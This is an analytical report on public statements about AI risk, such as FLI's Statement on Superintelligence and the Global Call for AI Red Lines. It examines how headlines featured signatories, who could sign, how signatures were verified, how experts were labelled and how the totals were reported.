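Many headlines avoid names. Some use broad categories, as in AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and The Verge's *A laundry list of public figures signed a new call*. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) does not mention the signatories, though the photographs beneath the headline show Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* leads with the organiser. Two headlines call Hinton and Bengio "godfathers":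 The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* and Quinn's *Apple Co-Founder & AI 'Godfathers' Call for Superintelligence Pause*, for the technology site DIGIT.

The remaining twelve headlines each name at least one signatory. Most put a celebrity, a businessman or a political figure first, as in Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and 800 others call for a ban* and Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. The AP story by O'Brien (2025) ran in Fortune under a headline naming Prince Harry, Meghan, Bannon and Wozniak.

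| Signatory named first | Headlines | Others named in those headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Prince Harry | 6: O'Brien for Fortune; Gizmodo; Castanet; Bloomberg Law; The Independent; Donaldson for GB News | Meghan (3), Bannon (3), Wozniak, Hinton, will.i.am |
| Steve Wozniak | 3: Harrison Dupré for Futurism; Engadget; Ammon News | Bannon, Prince Harry, Branson |
| Meghan | 1: Transformer | Bannon, Paolo Benanti (as the Pope's AI adviser) |
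| Steve Bannon | 1: Il Sole 24 Ore | Meghan |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1: SiliconANGLE | Bengio |
| Nickname or description only | 2: The Daily Beast; Quinn for DIGIT | |
| No signatory | 7: Davies for Euronews; Proto Thema; CBS News; AFP; Semafor; The Decoder; The Verge | |

Prince Harry's name is in seven of the 21 headlines, Bannon's in six and Meghan's in five. Hinton's is in two, or four counting the nickname. Bengio's, listed first on FLI's page, is in one, or three with the nickname. Ten of the twelve headlines with names include Harry, Meghan or Bannon, and only two include an AI researcher. Ammon News ran a headline about Wozniak and Branson, although its article says AI pioneers topped the list of signatories.

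The least expert signatories got the subject into the headlines, probably largely because of their novelty. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for years and had signed several statements, so another signature from either was hardly news. It was more unusual for a prince and a former Trump strategist to sign the same statement, and both CBS News and The Independent used "unlikely" in their headlines. Almost every article did mention FLI's scientists in the body.

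This is a convenience sample of English-language websites, and it leaves out newspaper front pages and the Fox and CNBC broadcasts that FLI mentions in its newsletter. The headlines are also not all independent, because Fortune, CBS News and Castanet ran versions of the same AP story, which opens with Prince Harry. Their headlines contain four names, no names and two names respectively, so each outlet's editors made their own choice, but from a text that put Harry first. Twenty-one headlines are too few to establish whether Harry really appeared more often than Bannon, although the gap between those two and Hinton is harder to attribute to chance. Counting names also doesn't show how many people read the articles, or whether a headline about Harry made anyone more willing to believe the scientists mentioned below it.

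### Laureates and former presidents

The Red Lines organisers were mainly addressing governments at the UN, and their list looks different. The Global Call for AI Red Lines page opens with totals of 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients. The first ten portraits are of Joseph Stiglitz, Juan Manuel Santos, Maria Ressa, Daron Acemoğlu, Mary Robinson, Francisco Sagasti, Ahmet Üzümcü, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and John Hopfield. Seven have a Nobel Prize in their title, counting Üzümcü, and three are former presidents, of Colombia, Ireland and Peru. Only Bengio is in neither group.

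Hinton and Bengio, who topped FLI's list, come eighth and ninth here. They are the only two of the opening names who built their careers in AI, although Hopfield, a physicist, shared Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. By that count, this list opens with even fewer AI researchers than FLI's. Russell, third on FLI's list, is eighteenth, and Stephen Fry, the best-known entertainer, is twenty-ninth. The lead organisers put themselves last. This is the order in 2026, and it may have changed since the launch as more people signed.

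Comments from eight signatories appear above the portraits, and Üzümcü's comes first. He ran the body that enforces the global ban on chemical weapons, though he has no special knowledge of AI. Diplomats who doubt that states can verify a prohibition may take him more seriously on that point than they would a computer scientist. Some signatories who aren't AI experts are therefore experts on another part of the demand, but that is harder to argue for Prince Harry, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

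The organisers planned the launch for the same audience of diplomats. Ressa spoke on the opening day of the General Assembly's high-level week, when many of the people the text addressed were in the building, and urged governments to define "what AI should never be allowed to do". FLI instead issued its statement through a press release.

Unlike FLI's list, the Red Lines list also includes senior people from the leading AI companies. Among them are OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The companies' chief executives are not among the portraits. The text may have been easier to sign because it does not say where the lines are, so an official of an AI company can support "red lines" without giving up any particular project.

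Semafor covered both statements, and its coverage of the call followed the organisers' emphasis more closely. *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) put the politicians in the headline, while Semafor's article on superintelligence a month later mentioned no people in its headline and carried a picture of celebrities. "World leaders" was generous, since the heads of state on the list had all left office. The call had no prince among its signatories for editors to feature, but one outlet's coverage can't settle whether statesmen get more respectful headlines than celebrities do.

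### Opponents on the same list

*The MisAnthropic Statement* of 2026 went further in mixing names from different camps. It is about one company, Anthropic, and responds to its public offering. It argues that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and that it has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The contact addresses on the page belong to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed last.

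In November 2026, the page listed about 90 people by name and title. The first five were the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Beside the list is a sign-on form that requires only a name and email address, with optional fields for title and affiliation. The page gives no eligibility criteria and does not show a total.

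Further down, people who have argued against each other for years appear within a few lines of one another. Nate Soares, who thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone, is directly above George Hotz, a programmer and prominent opponent of restricting AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos and wants AI to advance as fast as possible, is directly above Max Tegmark.

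The signatories disagree about AI, but they could sign together because the text gives each camp a reason to object to Anthropic. Soares can object that the company is racing towards something it calls dangerous, and Verdon that it uses talk of danger to win regulation that suits it. On FLI's list, Bannon and Rice disagree about most of politics but presumably agree that superintelligence should wait. Soares and Verdon disagree about whether it should, so their signatures are evidence only of a shared opinion of Anthropic, not of a consensus on AI safety.

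The titles also matter because some signatories have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Babuschkin's title mentions his connection to xAI. Hendrycks's title gives only his position at the Center for AI Safety, but the Red Lines page also lists him as an adviser to xAI and to Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. He may have given up those roles before the newer statement. If he had not, the shorter title omitted ties that a reader would want to know about when judging a criticism of a rival.

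## Who is allowed to sign

Once organisers have published a hybrid statement, people sign it through a form. *Sign the Call to Action for Safe & Ethical AI*, a Google form for another AI statement, has typical fields. Signers must enter their full name, affiliation and email address, and agree that the organisers may display their name and affiliation. The organisers use the email address only for verification. No rule excludes people without an institution, but they have to think of something to enter under "affiliation", which probably discourages a few.

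Statements differ more in how organisers vet entries after receiving them. Some check only that the signer is a real person, while others also decide whether the signer is important enough or whether their workplace qualifies.

### Open to anyone

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the most open rule. It says on its page of open letters that "individuals need to make their voices heard" about emerging technologies and their risks. A retired plumber can therefore sign the Statement on Superintelligence on the same terms as a professor of computer science, and each adds one to the total.

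Signers on the statement's site can also add a comment of up to 600 characters next to their name, according to *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a LessWrong post urging AI safety researchers to sign. This is a modest equivalent of the comments that headline signatories supplied for FLI's press release.

In a comment in the post, one signer, Tsvi, said he had hesitated because the text seemed to accept superhuman AI once there was some scientific consensus and public buy-in, and he thought it would still be too dangerous in many of those cases. He signed because he "technically" agreed with the wording. Another signer, Nate (presumably Nate Soares), did not think the public should have a veto over progress, although the statement's second condition comes close to giving it one. The post also suggests comments for libertarians and for people who think it would be a tragedy never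 to build superintelligence. Signers can use such comments to record reservations like Dan Weld's about the Asilomar principles. But readers would have to find them among tens of thousands of names, so the comments probably matter most to people who already know the signer.

The same author had circulated the statement in secret for months before its release. Anyone could sign from launch day, but before then a person had to know somebody who had the text.

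Some supporters don't want their names on a public list. A forum post that shared the Future of Life Institute (FLI) statement on launch day linked to two places to sign, the main website and Ekō's parallel petition. The poster guessed that Ekō checked signatures less and protected privacy more. Another supporter replied, recommending the main site to people who wanted their names to be public. Neither was speaking for FLI or Ekō. FLI adds Ekō's signatures to its total.

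If this petition works like Ekō's other one on AI, signers still give Ekō their name, email address and country, so they are anonymous to readers but not to Ekō. An anonymous signature adds to the total but does little for the common knowledge that FLI wants to create, because colleagues who sign cannot discover that they agree with each other.

Organisations can also support the statement, but less formally than they can support the Red Lines call. FLI's sharing kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, has a social media template where people who sign on behalf of an organisation can add its logo.

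### Two levels of checking

An open form invites false names, so FLI checks entries before publishing them. The Future of Life Institute describes two levels.

Every published signature goes through the basic email, filter and staff checks. The email check shows that somebody controls the address, but not that the address belongs to the person named. The filters catch automated and repeated entries. Only the staff reviewer is likely to notice when someone else has submitted a plausible entry in a famous person's name.

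FLI calls a signature "verified" if its staff have confirmed it directly with the person, or if the person has said publicly that they signed and FLI can link to the declaration. The second kind of evidence is better for readers because they can check it themselves instead of having to trust FLI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) posts this explanation with older letters, including the one on research priorities for AI. FLI probably applies the same checks to the Statement on Superintelligence, but the number of signatures makes careful review much harder. It announced more than 15,000 on launch day. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 250 hours, and the later total of 134,015 would take more than a year of full-time work. FLI doesn't say how long its reviewers spend. They most likely look closely at names that would embarrass the institute if they were false, and pass the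 rest quickly.

Checking prominent signatories more closely than members of the public would be sensible, because a forged signature from Geoffrey Hinton would mislead journalists, while one from an unknown person would barely change a six-figure total. Thousands of forged public signatures could distort that total, and spam and duplicate filters are the main defence against them.

Both levels establish identity and neither establishes expertise. A "verified" plumber is certainly the plumber, but may know nothing about AI.

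### The Red Lines review

Anyone who wants to sign the Global Call for AI Red Lines first chooses whether to do so as an individual or for an organisation. The organisers' review, which includes a confirmation email, can take up to 48 hours.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not define its standard of "significant standing or achievement", so the signatory list is the best guide to how the reviewers apply it. The individuals with portraits all have a recognisable claim, such as a ministerial post, a professorship or the leadership of an institute. The organisations vary much more. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the CyberPeace Institute appear alongside AI safety groups from Georgia Tech and Wisconsin, Cremicro Digital Marketing Agency and AI Edutainment GmbH. Some of the smaller ones may have achievements that their names don't reveal, but it looks as though the reviewers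 either set a lower bar for organisations or mainly check that they exist. The organisers say the purpose of the review is "to ensure the integrity of this global call", which could mean either.

The two routes help readers tell personal endorsements from institutional ones. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton of Anthropic signed as individuals, and neither company is among the organisations. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, signed as an organisation. Max Tegmark signed as an individual, but FLI, which he leads, is not listed.

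The lists of individuals and organisations overlap. Dan Hendrycks, Sneha Revanur and Miguel Luengo-Oroz signed as individuals, and their organisations, the Center for AI Safety, Encode and Spotlab.ai, signed too. In a small organisation, the person who decides to sign has often also signed as an individual. The more than 90 organisations therefore don't add 90 separate opinions to those of the 300 individuals.

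### The bar for the 2023 extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The page had a submission form, but CAIS listed only the names it thought met its standard.

Soon after the launch, a supporter complained in an online discussion that no new signatures seemed to have appeared since at least the day before the announcement. Anyone the supporter persuaded to sign, even someone well known in their field, would not find their name on the list. One person had already told the supporter that the signatories were impressive but the organisation behind the statement seemed untrustworthy. The delay also made the list less useful to academics, who wanted to know who at their own institution had signed and were unlikely to collaborate with Hinton. The supporter offered to find volunteers to help process names.

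Somebody who was helping the organisers replied that the team was working around the clock and had published some new signatures since the launch. They gave three reasons for the delay:

- The organisers had to decide who met the bar. They thought the letter would have more authority, and be more useful for coordination, if every name was above a certain level.
- Signers had to confirm their work email address. Some had missed the message, so the organisers made it more noticeable.
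- Some confirmed entries might still be fake, because the organisers couldn't tell whether the address belonged to the real person.

The organisers also added a notice to the form and the email explaining that names would not appear immediately. The supporter accepted that checking took time but thought CAIS should have had more people ready, because public attention would fade quickly.

The evidence that the delay made people trust CAIS less is one second-hand remark, so it shows only that this can happen. Much of the complaint was about speed. More staff would have solved that, but would not have settled whom the list was for. Little-known names could weaken a list meant to impress politicians and journalists, but they were the most useful ones if the list was meant to help worried researchers find each other, and CAIS was holding some of them back. The helper said the bar was good for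 coordination too. That is plausible for executives and officials, who need to see that other leaders agree, but much less so for a doctoral student who wants to know whether anyone in the department shares their concern.

Academics did not need to be senior to sign. The Center for AI Safety listed assistant professors at Tsinghua, Princeton and Stanford alongside Hinton and Bill Gates. The requirement for a work email probably also excluded some people, since retired engineers and independent researchers may not have one.

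CAIS's introduction also helps explain why FLI's preamble leaves out the general public. CAIS wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took the most severe risks seriously. That phrase suited CAIS's restricted list, and FLI almost certainly borrowed it even though anyone could sign FLI's statement.

### Employees, economists and AI researchers

Two statements from July 2026 are open mainly to particular occupations. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One copy lists 1,386 employees, from nearly a dozen firms according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports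 that the organisers verified the identities of the first 1,134 but does not explain how.

*Pacing the Frontier* is open to people at frontier AI companies, whatever their seniority. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and many less senior staff. The eligibility rule is a little loose because "frontier AI company" has no agreed meaning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* lists Mistral, Microsoft and Thinking Machines among the employers, and one published comment is from the chief scientist of Inherent, a much less prominent firm.

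An employee's signature doesn't commit the employer. Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but Huxiu reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his opposition to centralised regulation of AI on the same day. Signers also disagree about the request. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

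Economists organised the other statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which urges preparation for an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. It appeared on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, whom the lab described as economists and AI researchers. Two days later the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and the list included the historian Niall Ferguson, the technology investor Reid Hoffman and the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) also mentions executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab's description does not fit all of these people well, and the lab's announcement gives no rule about who may sign.

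Belonging to a profession doesn't make a signer disinterested. Buie-Moltz (2026) reports in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, is a University of Virginia economist on leave to lead economic research at Anthropic. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, calls the presence of company executives ambiguous, because they may understand best what they are building but may also be passing the problem to governments while they carry on racing. He also objects that most signatories belong to American and European institutions, although job losses would be global. Organisers who start from their own professional contacts will tend to produce such a list even if they turn nobody away.

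### What a name tells the reader

The table gives the likely outcome for four imaginary signers, based on how each statement's organisers describe its signatories and who is already on the list.

| Signer | Statement on Superintelligence | Red Lines call | 2023 extinction statement | *Pacing the Frontier* | *We Must Act Now* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher with no public profile | Yes | No | No | No | Probably not |
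| Assistant professor of computer science with no company post | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Probably |
| Junior engineer at OpenAI | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Former prime minister | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Probably |

The restricted lists can't be ranked neatly by openness. *Pacing the Frontier* is the only one that would certainly accept the junior engineer and the only one that would certainly reject the former prime minister. The Red Lines organisers would do roughly the opposite.

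Looser rules let more people sign, but readers can infer less from each name. FLI could not have collected 134,015 signatures under the Red Lines rule, but an unfamiliar name on its list shows only that somebody with a working email address agreed with the text. An unfamiliar name on the Red Lines list means the organisers judged that the person has some standing. One on *Pacing the Frontier* comes with an employer, which is more specific and easier to check. The Red Lines organisers' judgement is also less independent than it looks, because they want an impressive list and decide who counts as impressive.

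Much less information is lost when the signatory is famous. Hinton signed the extinction statement, the Red Lines call and the Statement on Superintelligence, and readers who know his work learn about as much from his name on an open list as on a restricted one, provided that he really signed. If organisers carefully check the well-known names, an open form therefore does less harm than it first seems. It mainly weakens the signatures of people like the assistant professor, who has relevant knowledge but whom few readers would recognise among thousands of names.

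Restrictions make it harder to interpret a missing name. If the schoolteacher isn't on FLI's list, the teacher most likely did not sign, signed privately through Ekō or never confirmed the email. If an academic isn't on the Red Lines list, another possibility is that they signed but failed the review. The organisers don't publish how many people they have turned down.

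## How signatories are labelled as experts or others

Organisers decide what readers see next to each accepted signature. For the Asilomar principles, FLI used two headings. "AI/Robotics Researchers" marked people as specialists, and "Other Endorsers" covered everybody else, so experts in other fields, such as international law, would be listed with the general public. Everyone signed through the same open form, and the headings were the quickest way to see how many signers worked in the field.

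### Who did the sorting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't explain who put each signer under a heading. Signers may have picked their own category on the form, or FLI's staff may have decided from the job titles. The best clues come from an older letter with the same two headings, which AI researchers announced in July 2015 to call for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. On its page for that letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), FLI takes responsibility for "signature verification and list management", but doesn't specify who sorted the signers.

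*Slaughterbots*, an article on the environmental website Ecohustler, includes a copy of the letter with names under each heading. Most are where one would expect. Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among the researchers. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk are the first two Other Endorsers, and FLI put them under the same heading for Asilomar. Some placements are odd. The researchers include a television journalist from Dubai, and the Other Endorsers include Barbara Simons, who had retired from IBM Research and is a past president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional body for computer scientists. The computer science professors Ivan Bratko and Pierre Wolper, and Scott Phoenix, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, are listed as researchers on the weapons letter but as Other Endorsers on the Asilomar list.

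Signers most likely chose their own categories. Staff following a written definition would probably not have moved two professors of computer science out of the research category, whereas people filling in a form eighteen months later could easily tick a different box. Sorting more than 20,000 weapons signatures by hand would also have taken a lot of work. This isn't certain, because careless staff could have made the same mistakes. But if signers did choose, the label shows only that they considered themselves researchers. The errors above are among the displayed names, which FLI had most reason to check, and nobody has published an error rate for the thousands of others.

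### The researcher share

Several counts from different dates divide the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles into researchers and others. Gizmodo Australia reported an early count of nearly 2,300 endorsers, including 880 researchers. FLI's page lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, and a slightly later count had 1,273 researchers among 3,814 signatories. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (State of California, 2023), a resolution by the state's legislature, gives the latest figures, 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others.

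*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced that over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 others had signed the weapons letter. *Autonomous Weapons*, an early copy on the news site Portside, gives 2,274 researchers among 15,178 signers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, later counted 20,171 signers. Ecohustler's copy gives the most recent split, with 3,462 researchers and 18,909 others.

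| Letter and count | Researchers | All signers | Researcher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, early report | 880 | nearly 2,300 | about 38% |
| Asilomar, split on FLI's page | 1,200 | 3,542 | 33.9% |
| Asilomar, slightly later | 1,273 | 3,814 | 33.4% |
| Asilomar, California resolution | 1,797 | 5,720 | 31.4% |
| Weapons letter, 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 12,700 | about 13% |
| Weapons letter, Portside copy | 2,274 | 15,178 | 15.0% |
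| Weapons letter, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 2,981 | 20,171 | 14.8% |
| Weapons letter, Ecohustler copy | 3,462 | 22,371 | 15.5% |
| Weapons letter, latest total | not published | 34,378 | unknown |

The researcher share of the Asilomar list fell even though the number of researchers roughly doubled. Of the 2,178 people who signed between the second and fourth counts in the table, 597 (about 27%) were researchers. The earliest signers probably came disproportionately from the conference and people connected to it, and later signers more from the wider public. The falling share therefore doesn't show that researchers were losing interest in the principles.

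Comparing the two letters' researcher shares can mislead in the same way. The weapons letter's share is less than half of Asilomar's, but nearly twice as many researchers signed it. Its share is low because so many other people signed too, perhaps because it is easier to form an opinion on killer robots than on 23 principles covering research culture, privacy and other topics. For most purposes the number of researchers is the more useful figure, though it is hard to interpret without knowing how many researchers there are in total.

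FLI did not keep its split between researchers and others up to date. Its Asilomar page lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others but a total of 5,720 signers, which leaves 2,178 in neither group. A reader who divided 1,200 by 5,720 would get 21%, but the true figure is 31%, so FLI has been understating its expert support by almost 600 people.

The weapons page is worse because the sentence that used to give the numbers of researchers and others now says only that the letter "has been signed by AI/Robotics researchers and others". FLI probably lost the numbers when it rebuilt its website, since the words around them are intact. If researchers still made up about 15% of signers, they would account for a little over 5,000 of the 34,378, but nobody outside FLI can check this.

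In Ecohustler's copy, 46 of the 63 displayed signatories are researchers, nearly three-quarters, compared with fewer than one in six of all signers. The letter's full title, *Autonomous Weapons: an Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers*, accurately described who wrote and launched it, but most of the people who signed it were not AI or robotics researchers.

### What other people did with the labels

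FLI's page clearly separates signatories under two headings, but other descriptions of the letters did not always keep this distinction. The magazine Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the weapons letter, "including visionaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking", although FLI had listed both men under the other heading. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, kept the groups separate. It reported that more than 1,000 leading researchers had signed, and that the letter had "also been signed by" technologists and experts such as Musk, Hawking and Steve Wozniak.

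The California legislators' resolution supporting the Asilomar principles describes the 3,923 Other Endorsers as "leaders in government, industry, and academia from across the globe". Some of them certainly were leaders, but anyone could sign the form, and FLI's heading meant only that these people endorsed the principles and weren't AI or robotics researchers.

The resolution's error is bigger than the magazine's. Musk and Hawking were two of more than 1,500 people, so removing them would barely have changed the researcher count. The resolution replaced "others" with a grander label for more than two-thirds of the list. Anyone who wants the total to sound impressive has a reason to make that change.

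### One total in 2025

FLI gives one total for all signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, although the preamble refers to "experts and public figures". Without the two headings used for Asilomar, readers cannot calculate the share of researchers.

FLI probably could not have sorted every signatory into experts and others, because some of the 71,390 signatures on the statement's own site came through Ekō, whose other AI petition doesn't ask what signers do for a living. FLI could have sorted the rest, at least roughly, by letting people tick a box.

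The new arrangement isn't obviously worse for FLI. If 2,000 AI researchers had signed, that would be more than signed the Asilomar principles but less than 3% of the total of 71,390. A critic could quote the percentage and FLI could quote the number, and both would be right. Giving only a single total avoids that argument, but it hides evidence that would help readers who care mainly about specialists. Those readers have to rely on the famous names or search the list themselves.

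The Red Lines organisers use different groups from FLI's old ones. They count prominent individuals, organisations, former heads of state and ministers, and recipients of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The last two groups classify people by the office they held or the prize they won, not by what they know about AI. These groups also overlap. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, could appear in both totals, so adding them together would count him twice. Bengio's Turing Award, for work on neural networks, goes into the same total as Joseph Stiglitz's Nobel in economics. The total of 15 laureates therefore doesn't show how many of the call's signatories do research on AI.

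### The badges on the Leiden Declaration

The Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, labels individual names instead of dividing the list. Its *Signatories* list has more than 4,400 entries, and many carry one of two badges, "ORCID" or "verified email". ORCID is a non-profit that gives researchers permanent identification numbers so that databases can tell apart people with the same name. Anyone can register for free.

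Of 200 entries from the list, 138 have the ORCID badge, 44 have the email badge and 18 have neither. One run of 100 entries has 15 names without a badge and another has three, so the proportions for all the signatories could be quite different.

The Leiden Declaration's *Verify by Email* explains how the email badge works. The signer enters an address and receives a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes. After clicking it, the signer types a display name and, optionally, an affiliation and a comment. If the address belongs to a university or similar institution, the site can suggest the affiliation from its records of academic domains and show the badge. The badge is therefore good evidence that the signer can read mail at that institution, but weaker evidence of the signer's name, which is self-reported. It does not distinguish a professor from a student or an administrator.

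The ORCID badge presumably means that the signer logged in to an ORCID account. Its main advantage over the email badge is that it links the signature to a record where readers may be able to find the person's publications, but that record can be empty. The people with ORCID badges include a bachelor's student at the University of Chicago, someone whose affiliation is an online high school, and several people who give no affiliation. Others work at a medical university and a geological institute. These people may know a lot about mathematics or AI, but the badge isn't evidence that they do.

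A missing badge is equally uninformative. Signatories without one include László Pyber of the Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest, a mathematics professor at Lille, and Nicole Berline, who has retired from the École polytechnique in France. Retired academics are likely to go without a badge, since they may have given up their institutional address and have little reason to register for an identifier. A high-school maths teacher has no badge either, although some signers comment on the effect of AI on teaching.

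The badges don't prevent people from signing twice. On the Leiden Declaration, two mathematicians each appear once with an ORCID badge and once with a verified email. Anybody comparing names would notice these duplicates. The mathematicians most likely forgot they had already signed, or wanted the other badge.

FLI's Asilomar label "AI/Robotics Researcher" describes a signatory's expertise, which is what readers want to know, but they can't tell what the label is based on. The Leiden badges are based on a working account or mailbox that an outside institution provides, but they prove only who somebody is or where they have an address. FLI's "verified" mark has the same limit. None of these labels shows that a signatory knows anything about the dangers of AI.

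### Who counts as an expert

Some people would be hard to place even if an organiser checked every CV. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force, but the autonomous weapons letter lists him as an Other Endorser. That seems right, because expertise in physics has little to do with how soon armies could deploy such weapons. The Red Lines organisers would have counted him among their laureates.

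Signatories from other fields are sometimes experts on part of a statement. Daron Acemoğlu, who signed the Red Lines call, is a Nobel laureate in economics and has spent much of his career studying how technology affects jobs. He is better qualified than Geoffrey Hinton on the mass unemployment mentioned in the call, while Hinton is the better authority on whether AI systems are already behaving deceptively. A single expert label for each person can't record this difference, because a person's expertise varies from one sentence of the text to another.

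AI executives are hard to classify for a different reason, since they may be researchers, managers or both. The weapons letter lists Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind under researchers and Musk under Other Endorsers. Hassabis is a scientist as well as a chief executive. Suleyman's title was co-founder and head of applied AI, which could describe a researcher or a manager. Phoenix's switch from one heading to the other may reflect the same uncertainty about how to classify founders of AI companies. Musk had co-founded OpenAI by the time of Asilomar, but he was still listed as an Other Endorser.

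Journalists have been less strict about whom they call experts. When company founders wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons in August 2017, the Future of Life Institute (2017) presented them as leaders of robotics and AI companies. Morris (2017) called them 116 "roboticists and AI researchers", including Musk, in the Fortune article *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*.

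Executives may have expertise that outside professors lack, because they know their companies' systems from the inside, but they usually also have more money at stake. Labelling them "experts" or "others" can't show both facts. The simplest solution is to print each signatory's employer next to their name, as the weapons letter does, and let readers judge. This works well for the displayed names but much less well for a total, since readers won't go through 20,000 affiliations.

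FLI's two headings serve policy specialists worst. Stephen Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, signed the weapons letter as an Other Endorser, as did Jean-Jacques Blais, a former Canadian defence minister. AI researchers are the right people to judge the letter's technical claim that autonomous weapons will be feasible "within years, not decades". But the letter also predicts an arms race and calls for an international ban. Goose knew far more about banning weapons than most professors of computer science, yet the heading groups him with someone who had never thought about the subject before signing.

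The demand in the Statement on Superintelligence also mixes technical and diplomatic questions. AI researchers can best judge whether a system is safe and controllable, but whether governments could agree on a prohibition and enforce it is a question about diplomacy. FLI's list includes Susan Rice, a former US ambassador to the United Nations and national security adviser, as a public figure if it gives her any label. She has probably spent more time negotiating international agreements than any of the scientists listed above her.

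## How signatures are counted and reported

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) displays a single signature total for the Statement on Superintelligence that combines the names it recruited before the launch, signatures from its public form and signatures from Ekō's parallel petition. Of the 71,390 signatures shown on the statement's site, 5,000 (7%) came from Ekō's petition and FLI collected the other 66,390.

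FLI's total of 71,390 includes 5,000 signatures from Ekō, which is probably a rounded figure. If so, the last few digits of the total mean very little. Some people may also have signed both petitions, and FLI does not say whether its duplicate filter covers Ekō's signatures. Any double counting would have a small effect, because the total would still be 66,390 if every Ekō signer had also signed on FLI's site.

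FLI does not say how many of the 66,390 signatures come from headline signatories. AFP reported just over 700 signatories on launch day. If most of them had signed privately, they make up about 1% of the total, and almost all the signatures FLI counts are from the public.

Some other totals may count organisations together with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signatories not to help make or use weapons that kill without human intervention. Both individuals and organisations can sign, and the page shows 5,218 signatures. A sentence further down once gave a separate number for each group, but those numbers are now missing, as they are from FLI's 2015 weapons letter. If the 5,218 covers both groups, a company with thousands of staff counts the same as one student. FLI also lists 30 countries that have endorsed a ban at the United Nations,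 but says they did so independently of the pledge.

Totals can also fall if the Future of Life Institute (FLI) removes signatures. Its *AI Principles* page asks anyone whose signature appears in error to get in touch, and the superintelligence site has a contact address for corrections. FLI does not publish how many signatures it has removed.

### From 700 to 15,000 on one day

Reports on the launch of the superintelligence statement gave different signature counts. AFP reported over 700, Gizmodo reported over 1,300, and FLI announced more than 15,000 the same day. These numbers cover different groups, so they do not necessarily conflict.

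The lowest figures mainly cover people who signed before the public could. AFP's 700 and the 850 reported by Ammon News are consistent with the "hundreds of others" whom Hardin mentions in addition to the best-known names in FLI's release. FLI's 15,000 also includes everyone who signed after the form opened. The first 700 signatures took months of private recruitment and the rest came within a few hours of publicity, so the difference does not show that support grew twentyfold in a day.

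It is less clear who is counted in Gizmodo's figure of 1,300 and The Daily Beast's 2,000. They probably combine the early signatories with the first members of the public to sign, in which case both figures were out of date within the hour.

| Date | Reported figure | Source | Whom it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | over 700 | AFP | Mostly people who signed before the launch |
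| Launch coverage | over 850 | Ammon News | Mostly people who signed before the launch |
| Launch coverage | over 1,300 | Gizmodo | Early signatories and some of the public |
| Launch coverage | more than 2,000 | The Daily Beast | Early signatories and some of the public |
| 22 October 2025 | over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute | Everyone |
| Within days | more than 29,000 | Turning Point USA | Everyone |
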